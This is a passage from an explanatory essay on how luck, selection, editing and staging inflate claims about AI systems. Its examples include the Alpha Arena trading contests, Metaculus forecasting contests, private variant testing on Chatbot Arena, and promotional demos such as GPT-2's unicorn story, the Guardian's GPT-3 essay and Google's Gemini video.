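| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | -45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | -62.7% | $4,126 |

The two sources agree on the winners but differ by up to 13 percentage points on the losers, and they put Grok and Gemini in opposite order. The press drew quite different lessons from the same contest. Malik's article was headlined *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (2025), and Protos' was headlined *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

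### What 17 days of trading can show

Seventeen days is 0.047 of a year, and the square root of that is 0.216. Since $t = IR \times \sqrt{T}$, a trader would need an annual information ratio of

$$\frac{2}{0.216} \approx 9.3$$

to expect a t-statistic of 2. The fund manager with a ratio of 0.5 could expect a t of about 0.1 in 17 days.

Leverage doesn't help distinguish skill from luck, because it multiplies the gain and the risk by the same amount. Trading more often helps only if the trades are separate bets. In one trade that Nof1 published, Claude reviewed a Bitcoin position 443 times in under 16 hours and held it every time, so those 443 decisions amount to one bet.

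The same trade shows how much risk the models took. Bitcoin rose 2.6%, and the position gained $1,756, more than 17% of Claude's original stake. On the third day, Claude had three open positions, all bets on rising prices, together worth about 7.4 times its account. Its account was up 23% at that point, slightly more than Qwen's winning return, but Claude finished the contest with a large loss.

A rough t-statistic for Qwen divides its return by an estimate of how far luck could move an account in 17 days. The six final returns have a standard deviation of about 34.5 percentage points, whichever source is right about the losers. If all of that spread were luck and all of Qwen's return were alpha, its t-statistic would be 22.3/34.5, or about 0.65. The spread probably includes some real differences between the models, which would make this figure too low. But Sina notes that the contest had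 no Bitcoin benchmark, so nobody subtracted what Qwen earned simply from exposure to the coins.

Qwen was also the best of six. With the same spread and an average return of zero, a single unskilled account would gain 22% or more about 26% of the time. If six such accounts had independent luck, at least one would do so about 83% of the time. These figures assume a bell curve, which is a crude fit for leveraged trading. The six accounts traded the same coins over the same days, so their results weren't independent. If they had all held identical positions, the chance would be 26%, so the right figure is somewhere between 26% and 83%. Even 26% is too high for the result to be good evidence that Qwen had skill.

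Shared exposure also limits how much Nof1 could have learned by running more copies of each model, since every copy would have traded in the same market over the same two weeks. Averaging the results of a hundred copies of Qwen would have removed the luck that comes from the model's own randomness. But if those two weeks suited the way Qwen trades, every copy might have made money and then lost it in the next two weeks.

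The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) compares the models with simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, but random trading matched the better of the two in about 10% of simulations. If each random account had that chance, at least one of six independent accounts would have matched it about 47% of the time. The market turned soon afterwards and Qwen ended with barely $12,000, so it would have looked much more impressive in an article published in late October.

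Nof1 warned that "early successes may be the result of luck" and listed the short period and small sample among the contest's flaws. It had run several trials before the launch, and the rankings changed from one to the next. Fees took most of the early profits, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions. The contest therefore tested each model with one particular prompt, after trials whose full results Nof1 didn't publish.

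Nof1 found that the models' trading habits were much more stable across runs than their rankings. Claude rarely bet on falling prices in any run, and Qwen consistently took the largest positions. This is plausible even with so little data, because a model's habits can be observed over thousands of decisions, while its profit may depend on a few large bets.

### Later contests

Nof1 ran a second contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, each with different rules. In one account the model had no extra restrictions, in another it had to cut losses, in a third it could see its rivals' balances and ranks, and in the fourth it had a looser limit on leverage. Sina reports that the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their combined $320,000 and that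 only six made money.

Grok 4.20 was the best model. Its account that could see its rivals gained 34.6%, but its four accounts together gained 12.1%, so the other three must have averaged about 4.6%. The 34.6% gain is the best of 32 results, so the 12.1% gain is better evidence about the model, though it is still the best of eight models.

The first season's winners, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, did badly in a later season, although the assets had changed and the period was again very short. Aigazine's *GROK-4.20 Dominates AI Trading with 12.11% Returns*, from a minor site that is openly enthusiastic about Grok, gives their balances shortly after the season closed as $5,953 and $5,940 respectively, a loss of about 40% each.

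Qwen came first again in a six-week test of live trading in 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that it gained nearly 10%, while DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1%. Qwen has therefore won two of three contests. If ranks were random, the winner of the first contest would still have about a 23% chance of winning at least one of two later contests with eight entrants each.

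The evidence that these systems usually lose money is stronger than the evidence for any winner, because it doesn't depend on picking one result. Sina cites a tally by Flat Circle, which tracks 11 live trading platforms of this kind and found that the median model made money on only two. Season 2 of Alpha Arena had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to run it for longer and add comparison accounts that buy and hold, which would make it possible to estimate alpha.

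### Backtests over longer periods

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices, so it can cover decades in a few days. Over 20 years, an information ratio of 0.45 gives an expected t-statistic of about 2.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested language-model trading strategies over two decades on more than 100 stocks, because earlier tests had covered short periods and few stocks. Their backtesting framework, FINSABER, corrected for survivorship bias by including companies that had since left the stock exchange, so a strategy could lose money on a firm that failed. The advantages that earlier papers had reported shrank sharply. The models took too little risk when the market rose, so they trailed a passive investor, and too much when it fell, so they lost heavily.

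Unlike a simple trading rule, a language model may have been trained on text about which companies later prospered. That should improve its backtest results, so poor results are more convincing than good ones. A spectacular backtest is weak evidence unless the test period began after the model's training data ended.

Even a test on held-back data can overstate a trading system's skill if the developer holds back the wrong days. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that ranked futures contracts by expected performance. Scores on test days drawn at random from the whole period exceeded scores on a later private test by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs. The score was a rank correlation, which can't go above 1, so 0.2 is a large error. The gaps were smaller in tests that kept the days in order. A random test day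 usually has training days on both sides, so the agent has probably seen much of the same market trend.

### Profits on prediction markets

AI companies also cite profits from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a start-up founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one such market. Another company told Alexander it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck but believed both companies, partly because the second had also done well on prediction markets.

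If every bet is at fair odds, a bettor's chance of multiplying a stake by $M$ is at most $1/M$, however they bet. In the first story, $35 became $2 million, which is about 57,000 times the stake. The chance of one unskilled bettor doing this is therefore at most about one in 57,000, and fees make it smaller.

Alexander met the founder at a prediction market conference, where people who have won a lot are likely to turn up. The AI's winnings would be strong evidence of skill if he had chosen the founder before the betting began. If 57,000 people had each started with $35 and kept betting their entire balance, about one of them would be expected to win as much by luck. Far fewer people probably bet that recklessly, so luck doesn't easily explain the result either. A complete list of the AI's bets would be more useful than the total, because hundreds of modest wins are harder to attribute to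 luck than 16 doublings in a row.

### The Metaculus Cup

Skill is somewhat easier to tell from luck in forecasting contests than in trading. Entrants give probabilities for dozens or hundreds of events and get a score on each one, so luck is more likely to average out. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, several times a year. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won the contest before.

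A high rank among many entrants may be less impressive than it sounds. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives figures for three earlier Cups, in which Metaculus entered its own bot.

| Cup | Entrants | Entrants who forecast over 75% of questions | Rank of Metaculus's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 | 37th |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 | 33rd |

In spring 2026 the bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who forecast most of the questions. Most entrants drop out or answer only a few questions, so beating them shows little more than persistence. For a claim about winning the Cup, the relevant number of competitors is probably closer to 50 than to 1,000.

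The Cup is also short, with about fifty questions, according to Alexander. The results of another Metaculus contest, discussed below, imply that a leading bot's score varied by about 30 points from one question to the next. Over fifty questions, its total would have a standard deviation of about 200 points. On 20 August the leading bot, laertes, was 40 points ahead of the best human, according to the leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Rivals answer the same questions, so their scores are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.9, the totals of two equally good entrants would typically differ by about 90 points. The Cup scores forecasts over a question's whole lifetime, which may reduce the variation somewhat.

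The winner's identity is therefore weak evidence of skill, but the share of bots near the top is better. Bots held five of the top ten places that day, which no single lucky run could produce. How much this shows still depends on how many bots entered, since enough mediocre bots would put a few in the top ten by chance. De Neufville, who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

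### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a contest designed to compare bots with the best human forecasters. In spring 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on questions that only the bots answered, then compared a team of the top ten with ten professionals on 99 other questions. Any luck that helped a bot qualify did not carry over to the new questions. The professionals, whom Metaculus had picked for their past records, had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts.

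For each side, Metaculus combined the ten forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happened, the bot team's score was

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right),$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities that the teams gave it. If the professionals said 80% and the bots 72%, the bots lost about 10.5 points. Zero means equal accuracy.

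| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | -11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | -8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | -17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | -20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and covers questions from May to August. The gap of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to one team giving a 49.87% chance to an event that the other puts at 50%. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the season was too short to tell which group was better, and either could have been ahead by about six points. The results do rule out a gap of 20 points like the one a year earlier, so the evidence that the bots improved is much stronger than the evidence that they now equal the professionals.

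The size of the professionals' lead in the spring results also depends on the measure. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the questions were independent and each side were equally likely to win each one. The bots' average score was nearly as good because they won many of their questions by larger margins.

The top-ranked bot is the best of many entrants, identified after the results are in, so its score tends to rise as more bots enter, even if no bot improves. In spring, professionals took nine of the top ten individual places. In summer they took six, including the top four. Some of that change may come from the number of bots, which grew from 173 to 274 while the number of professionals stayed at ten. The team average measures the accuracy of the pooled forecasts of ten bots, which Metaculus chooses by their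 performance on other questions. A larger field can raise this average only by supplying better bots. The average doesn't show how good a typical bot is, and when Wilson pooled all 274, they scored -12.08.

Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. The team comparison is consistent with AI equalling them but provides no evidence that it beats them. Alexander also cites ForecastBench, a separate test whose organisers announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment, which provides human forecasts to clients, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, arguing that AI systems rely on market prices and change their forecasts whenever the market moves. It also cites the professionals' large lead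 in Metaculus's contests, but the two 2026 seasons have since made that evidence out of date. Its point that those questions are all short-term still holds, and the FutureEval results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

### Whether winning forecasters repeat

Six of the ten bots chosen in spring were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions not used to choose them. If the 173 bots had been ranked at random, 0.6 of the ten would have done so on average. GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, the two highest-placed bots in the main tournament, also took first and second place among bots on those 99 questions. Some of this persistence may reflect reliability rather than judgment, because Metaculus ranks bots by total score and a bot that keeps crashing will miss questions in both sets.

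Ranks within the leading group are much less certain. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with margins of error of roughly four points, and Metaculus couldn't clearly separate them. Metaculus ranks bots by total score partly because a bot that answers few questions can get a high average by luck. The bot in 41st place had a top-five average but had answered only 51 of 297 questions.

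There is also some evidence that bots' performance persists between contests. The three bots in the Cup's top five on 20 August were laertes, cassi and manticAI. In spring, laertes had qualified for the FutureEval team, cassi had finished sixth in the full bot tournament, and manticAI had qualified for the team and finished fourth in the tournament. This is a better record than that of Alpha Arena's winners, probably in large part because of the number of questions. But Metaculus lets developers update their bots between and during contests, so a bot with the same name may be a different system. The next Cup began on 28 August 2026 and runs until 1 January 2027.

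## Private model variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in May 2023, asks visitors which of two answers they prefer and ranks the models by the votes. It uses votes because most chatbot requests have no later outcome to score an answer against, unlike the questions that forecasting bots answer on Metaculus. Journalists and AI companies treat the ranking as a standard measure of quality. The Arena lets developers test models whose scores the public never sees, whereas Metaculus publishes results for weak entrants too.

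### From votes to a rating

Chatbot Arena's operators later renamed the site LMArena, then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it chooses, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote.

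A simple share of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}.$$

The Arena's software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then multiplies them by $400/\ln 10$ and adds a constant to convert them to points. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 10 points ahead should win about 51%. The score measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, which may differ from how often the answers are right.

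### The 27 variants attributed to Meta

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large developers had tested many versions of a model under code names and published the score of only one. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study because the site seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

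The Arena's public data leaves out private tests. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a program that collected about 150 contests a day between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. They used the answers to attribute 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Meta ran its tests just before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

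The count of 27 private Meta variants is approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several code-named systems identified themselves as ChatGPT but came from the Arena team's own experiments. Seven of the 27 have code names beginning "unicorn-engine", and their attribution rests on only 18 answers in total. Since anyone can download and retrain Meta's earlier models, some of the seven could be another company's work. The evidence is better for the other 20, which gave between 8 and 73 answers each. Another 14 private models never named a maker in their answers, so Meta's true number could also be higher.

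### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer submits $n$ equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the published score will be too high on average by $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve:

$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that the other $n-1$ draws all fall below $x$. The result is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. So the best of 27 identical variants is overrated by about $2\sigma$, and going from 27 to 50 adds only another quarter of $\sigma$.

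The size of $\sigma$ depends on the number of votes. When two models are equally strong, each vote carries a quarter of a unit of statistical information about $\beta$, so after $v$ votes the standard error of $\beta$ is $2/\sqrt{v}$. Singh and colleagues convert this to Arena points:

$$\sigma = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{v}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

| Votes per variant | σ in points | Overrating, best of 2 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
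|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Quadrupling the number of votes halves the bias. Votes cast after the developer chose a variant reduce it faster, because the developer didn't choose the variant for doing well in them. If the Arena pools $f$ fresh votes with $v$ old ones, the bias shrinks to roughly $v/(v+f)$ of its original size. For the best of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, 2,000 fresh votes would cut the 13-point bias to about 8 points, and 27,000 would cut it to about 1. The unearned lead shrinks after release, much as incubated funds lost their advantage once the public could buy them.

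### Two experiments with Cohere's models

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the Arena twice without telling the Arena team that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

If those are 95% margins, $\sigma$ was about 11 points, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes per copy. Two identical models would then differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time. The gap is ordinary noise, but it moved the model four places. A developer who always published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

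They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

Singh and colleagues assumed real differences of this kind in their simulations. In one, the variants' true scores differed but averaged 1200, and testing 20 variants raised the highest score found by about 50 points. In another, a developer with weaker models on average outranked a stronger competitor by testing several variants while the competitor submitted one.

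### The Arena team's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. The team's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, addresses an earlier version of the main simulation, which showed a gain of about 100 points. It objects that Singh and colleagues drew scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen arbitrarily, and didn't use the Bradley-Terry model. The revised paper describes simulated votes and a Bradley-Terry fit, which answers part of the objection. But the gain still depends mainly on how much the variants differ in true quality, which developers haven't published.

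The Arena team ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found differences it called negligible with up to 50 identical submissions. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the calculation above gives 14. Singh and colleagues' revised appendix gives 17.7 for the same case, partly because its approximation, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, is too high for 50 variants. The two sides' estimates for identical variants are therefore close, and the Arena team is right that luck alone could not add 100 points.

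The word "negligible" is more debatable. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes, which few users would notice, but the Aya-Vision-8B test shows that a 17-point difference can move a model four places. The team also assumes in its note that each variant gets at least 3,000 votes. The margins of error in the Aya-Vision-8B test imply only about 1,000, and with that many votes each, the best of 50 identical variants would be overrated by about 25 points.

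The team's most important objection is that the simulation mixes luck with real improvement. Finding a developer's best model, it argues, is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an example, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2+6.3^2}\approx 21,$$

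and the best one will be about 42 points above the average variant. The shrinkage formula used for funds gives the real share of that lead:

$$\frac{20^2}{20^2+6.3^2}\approx 0.91.$$

About 38 points come from choosing a better variant and about 4 from luck. Luck adds 13 points when the variants are identical, but it adds less here because real differences mostly decide which variant comes first.

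Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as selection bias and note that it never vanishes, however many votes come in. That description is misleading for someone deciding whether to use the published model, because the 38 points are real and will survive fresh votes. The selection is a bigger problem for someone comparing two developers. If one tried 27 variants and the other tried one, the ranking compares the first developer's best variant with the second's only entry, so it is weak evidence of which developer usually builds better models.

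LMArena responds to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, and says this was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the claim that Cohere was shut out. However, LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear about this.

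The reply does less to answer the complaint about hidden scores. The team first responded publicly that it published a score only for the model a developer released. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that this still lets a developer test dozens of variants and release the highest scorer. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a note beside each leading model showing how many variants its developer had tested and what they had scored. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports a total of more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models. Readers can't tell from a site-wide total whether a particular score was the best of two or the best of 27.

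### Llama 4 and the model that voters preferred

A variant can be better at winning votes without being better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge, rather than human voters, decided the ArenaHard results. The experiment therefore can't measure how many Arena points such training would add, but it suggests that the improvement is narrow.

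Llama 4 is a much more conspicuous case. Meta announced the models on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. This version ranked second on the Arena, but Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that it was a different model from the one Meta released.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, which showed that it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

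Luck probably explains little of that fall. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that tuning a version of Maverick to reach the top of the Arena had been "relatively easy", and that the released version had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

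The experimental model's high rank accurately reflected voters' preference for its answers, but it was poor evidence about the model people could download. More votes for the experimental version would have measured its appeal more precisely without making its rank better evidence about the downloadable model.

### The Arena's current rules

Arena has since tightened its rules on substitution. Its policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer seeking a score at an early public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers can't stop the test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends.

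A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private testing. A developer may test several variants under code names, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Each test normally runs until the rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If the developer releases a tested variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. In 2025 LMArena proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy applies to any variant tested before release but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed.

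Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to permanently publish every tested variant's score and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The policy contains neither rule, and it doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tested. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, according to its *FAQ*, so it has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive.

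Arena now shows the range of ranks each model could hold, based on the confidence intervals of all the scores. This helps readers see when two models are too close to separate, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for private selection. If a developer publishes the best of 27 identical variants, the 95% interval from the test votes will lie entirely above the true score about half the time, since $1-0.975^{27}\approx 0.50$. An interval based only on votes cast after the developer chose the variant would not have this problem.

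## Curated text, edited film and robot videos

An Arena rating at least summarises thousands of votes, but many people first encounter a new AI system through a sample story, short film or robot video, where the maker chooses everything they see. Some makers have printed the number of tries beside each sample. Others have said nothing about selection, or have made the system appear to do something it didn't do.

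Makers can improve a demonstration by editing and staging as well as by selection. Selection misleads people about how often a system succeeds, but the chosen success did happen. Editing changes or joins outputs after the system has produced them, so an edited sample may be better than anything the system produced in one attempt. Staging makes the system appear to work under conditions it didn't face, for example by speeding up film of a slow robot, and so misleads people about what task the system performed.

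### Ten tries for a story about unicorns

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that continued text a user gave it. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, included a sample that became famous. A person wrote the opening, which reported that scientists had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 added nine paragraphs, inventing a biologist called Dr. Jorge Pérez and keeping him in the story to the end. The label above the model's text read "machine-written, 10 tries", and every other sample in the post had a similar label.

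| Text that GPT-2 had to continue | Tries |
|---|---|
| A stolen train carriage of nuclear material | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs | 1 |
| OpenAI's description of GPT-2 | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| English-speaking unicorns | 10 |
| A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 |
| An argument against recycling | 25 |

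The eight samples came from 70 tries. OpenAI added that GPT-2 seemed to write reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and that it could do poorly on technical or obscure topics.

A reader can't turn these labels into success rates without knowing when the team stopped. If it stopped at the first good sample, 25 tries means 24 failures. At a 50% success rate, 24 failures in a row would have a chance of about 1 in 17 million, so the Kennedy prompt would have to be much harder than the familiar topics. If the team made 25 samples and kept the best, many of the others may have been nearly as good. There is also no objective test of whether a story succeeds. The unicorn sample calls the animals "four-horned", which a stricter judge might have counted as a failure.

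The labels give the number of attempts at each prompt, but not the number of prompts tried. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the team chose the samples by hand and was therefore "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed the samples were not too unrepresentative. This selection most affects the three first-try successes. If GPT-2 succeeded half the time on familiar topics, a team that tried six such prompts once each could expect three successes.

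In May 2019 OpenAI also released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling settings, so researchers could see what GPT-2 usually wrote. The unicorn story is now only of historical interest as evidence of ability, since current models routinely write a coherent page on the first try. But most samples people post today come with less information about how they were selected than OpenAI gave in 2019.

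### An essay spliced from eight outputs

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The text came from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, gave it an opening paragraph and instructions to write about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI. He generated eight essays, and the newspaper's US opinion editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, combined parts of them into one.

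A note below the article explained all this, but the Guardian did not publish the eight originals or list its edits, as The Next Web complained in *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020). Porr later said all the content came from GPT-3 "but not verbatim", according to Laura Smith in California Magazine.

Fontanella-Khan gave her reasons in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020). The eight essays differed in style and argument, and she wanted readers to see the range. She said that printing all eight "would have seemed like just too much" and that editors treat human writers' drafts the same way. She thought the piece represented GPT-3's best output. Charlie Beckett, who runs a journalism and AI project at the London School of Economics, called it a reasonable piece of journalism but would have liked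 to see the raw material.

The comparison with human writers is fair for the question of whether the article was worth reading. It works less well as an account of GPT-3's best output, because splicing can produce an essay far better than the best of the eight. Suppose an essay has ten paragraphs and each paragraph GPT-3 writes has an even chance of being good, independently of the others. One whole essay is then good from start to finish with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of eight essays is good throughout is still only 0.8%. But an editor who can take each paragraph from any of the eight will find a good version of all ten with probability

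$$(1-0.5^8)^{10} \approx 0.96.$$

This assumes that paragraphs from different essays fit together, which they often wouldn't, and GPT-3 may have written good paragraphs much more or less than half the time. Still, it shows why the number eight means little. Choosing the best of eight whole outputs would have been mild selection that readers could have allowed for. After the splicing, readers can't tell whether GPT-3 ever sustained an argument for 500 words, which was the most interesting thing the article appeared to prove. Publishing the eight essays online would have answered that question with almost no effort.

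### Google's conversation with Gemini

In December 2023 Google released the video "Hands-on with Gemini" to promote its new family of models. In it, a person draws a picture and makes a coin disappear while a friendly voice comments on each action. Google said in a footnote that it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers, as Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* notes.

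The spoken conversation in Google's Gemini video never took place. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, asked Google how it had made the video, and the company told her it had worked by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to Deseret News (2023). Gemini answered in writing, and the voice that viewers heard was reading out the typed prompts and answers.

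*Google's Multimodal Challenger* points out that the video also omitted some prompts. In one scene, Gemini appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few silent hand gestures, but Google's developer post shows that the typed prompt included the hint that it was a game. Android Authority reports that Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, referred critics to that post. Google had disclosed its method, but on a page for programmers that few of the video's viewers would have read.

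Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference a few days later, saying, "All the prompts and the model responses are real" (Fortune, 2023). Even if every response was real, the video misrepresented the task. Identifying a game from three still photographs and a hint is much easier than noticing it in live video, where a system has to work out for itself which moments matter and when to speak.

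According to Assembly, Google edited together successful responses, so the demo involved selection as well as staging. Even with a full count of attempts, viewers would still have had the main false impression, that Gemini was conversing live. They would have taken its success rate on still images and typed prompts as its success rate in live conversation.

The Decoder (2023) judged that Gemini did have the underlying abilities, such as interpreting images. Google has since released Gemini Live, a version of its assistant that accepts speech and a live camera feed. Such products are good evidence of what AI systems can do now, because anyone can try them, but they don't make the 2023 video better evidence about the model Google had then.

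### How much footage "Air Head" used

"Air Head" is a film of less than a minute and a half about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Shy Kids, a Toronto production group, made it in early 2024 with Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had let a few artists use before its public release. OpenAI used the film to promote Sora, and many viewers thought it was close to what Sora produced from a written prompt.

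Patrick Cederberg, who handled the film's post-production, gave a franker account to the visual effects site fxguide in April 2024. He guessed that the group had generated about 300 seconds of footage for every second it used, which would be 7.5 hours for 90 seconds of film. He also put the total at hundreds of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds each. That implies a lower ratio, since even 900 clips of 20 seconds would make only 200 seconds of footage per second of film. He said his maths was bad, but by either estimate the group discarded well over 90% of what Sora made.

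The group also used ordinary effects software to fix errors in the shots it kept, such as the balloon being the wrong colour or having a face on it. Its members wrote the story and added the sound too.

A ratio of 300 to 1 doesn't mean that Sora failed 299 times out of 300, since directors of ordinary films also discard most of what they shoot, including good takes of scenes that no longer fit. "Air Head" is good evidence that a skilled crew could make an appealing short with Sora in 2024, but poor evidence that Sora could keep one character looking the same from shot to shot, because the crew repaired that weakness. Newer generators produce longer clips with sound, but their films are hard to interpret for the same reason whenever a crew repairs the shots before release.

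### What a robot video can hide

A video of a robot clearing a table doesn't show who or what was controlling the robot, though it seems harder to fake than a conversation because the robot did move the plates. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt, then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. When a person steers a robot remotely, the video is evidence about its joints and grip but not its software.

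Playing a robot video at four times normal speed makes a three-minute chore appear to take 45 seconds. A rehearsed scene hides how narrow the robot's ability is, because the team may have trained it on the same table with the same cup. Cutting failed takes can make a robot that succeeds in one attempt out of ten look reliable.

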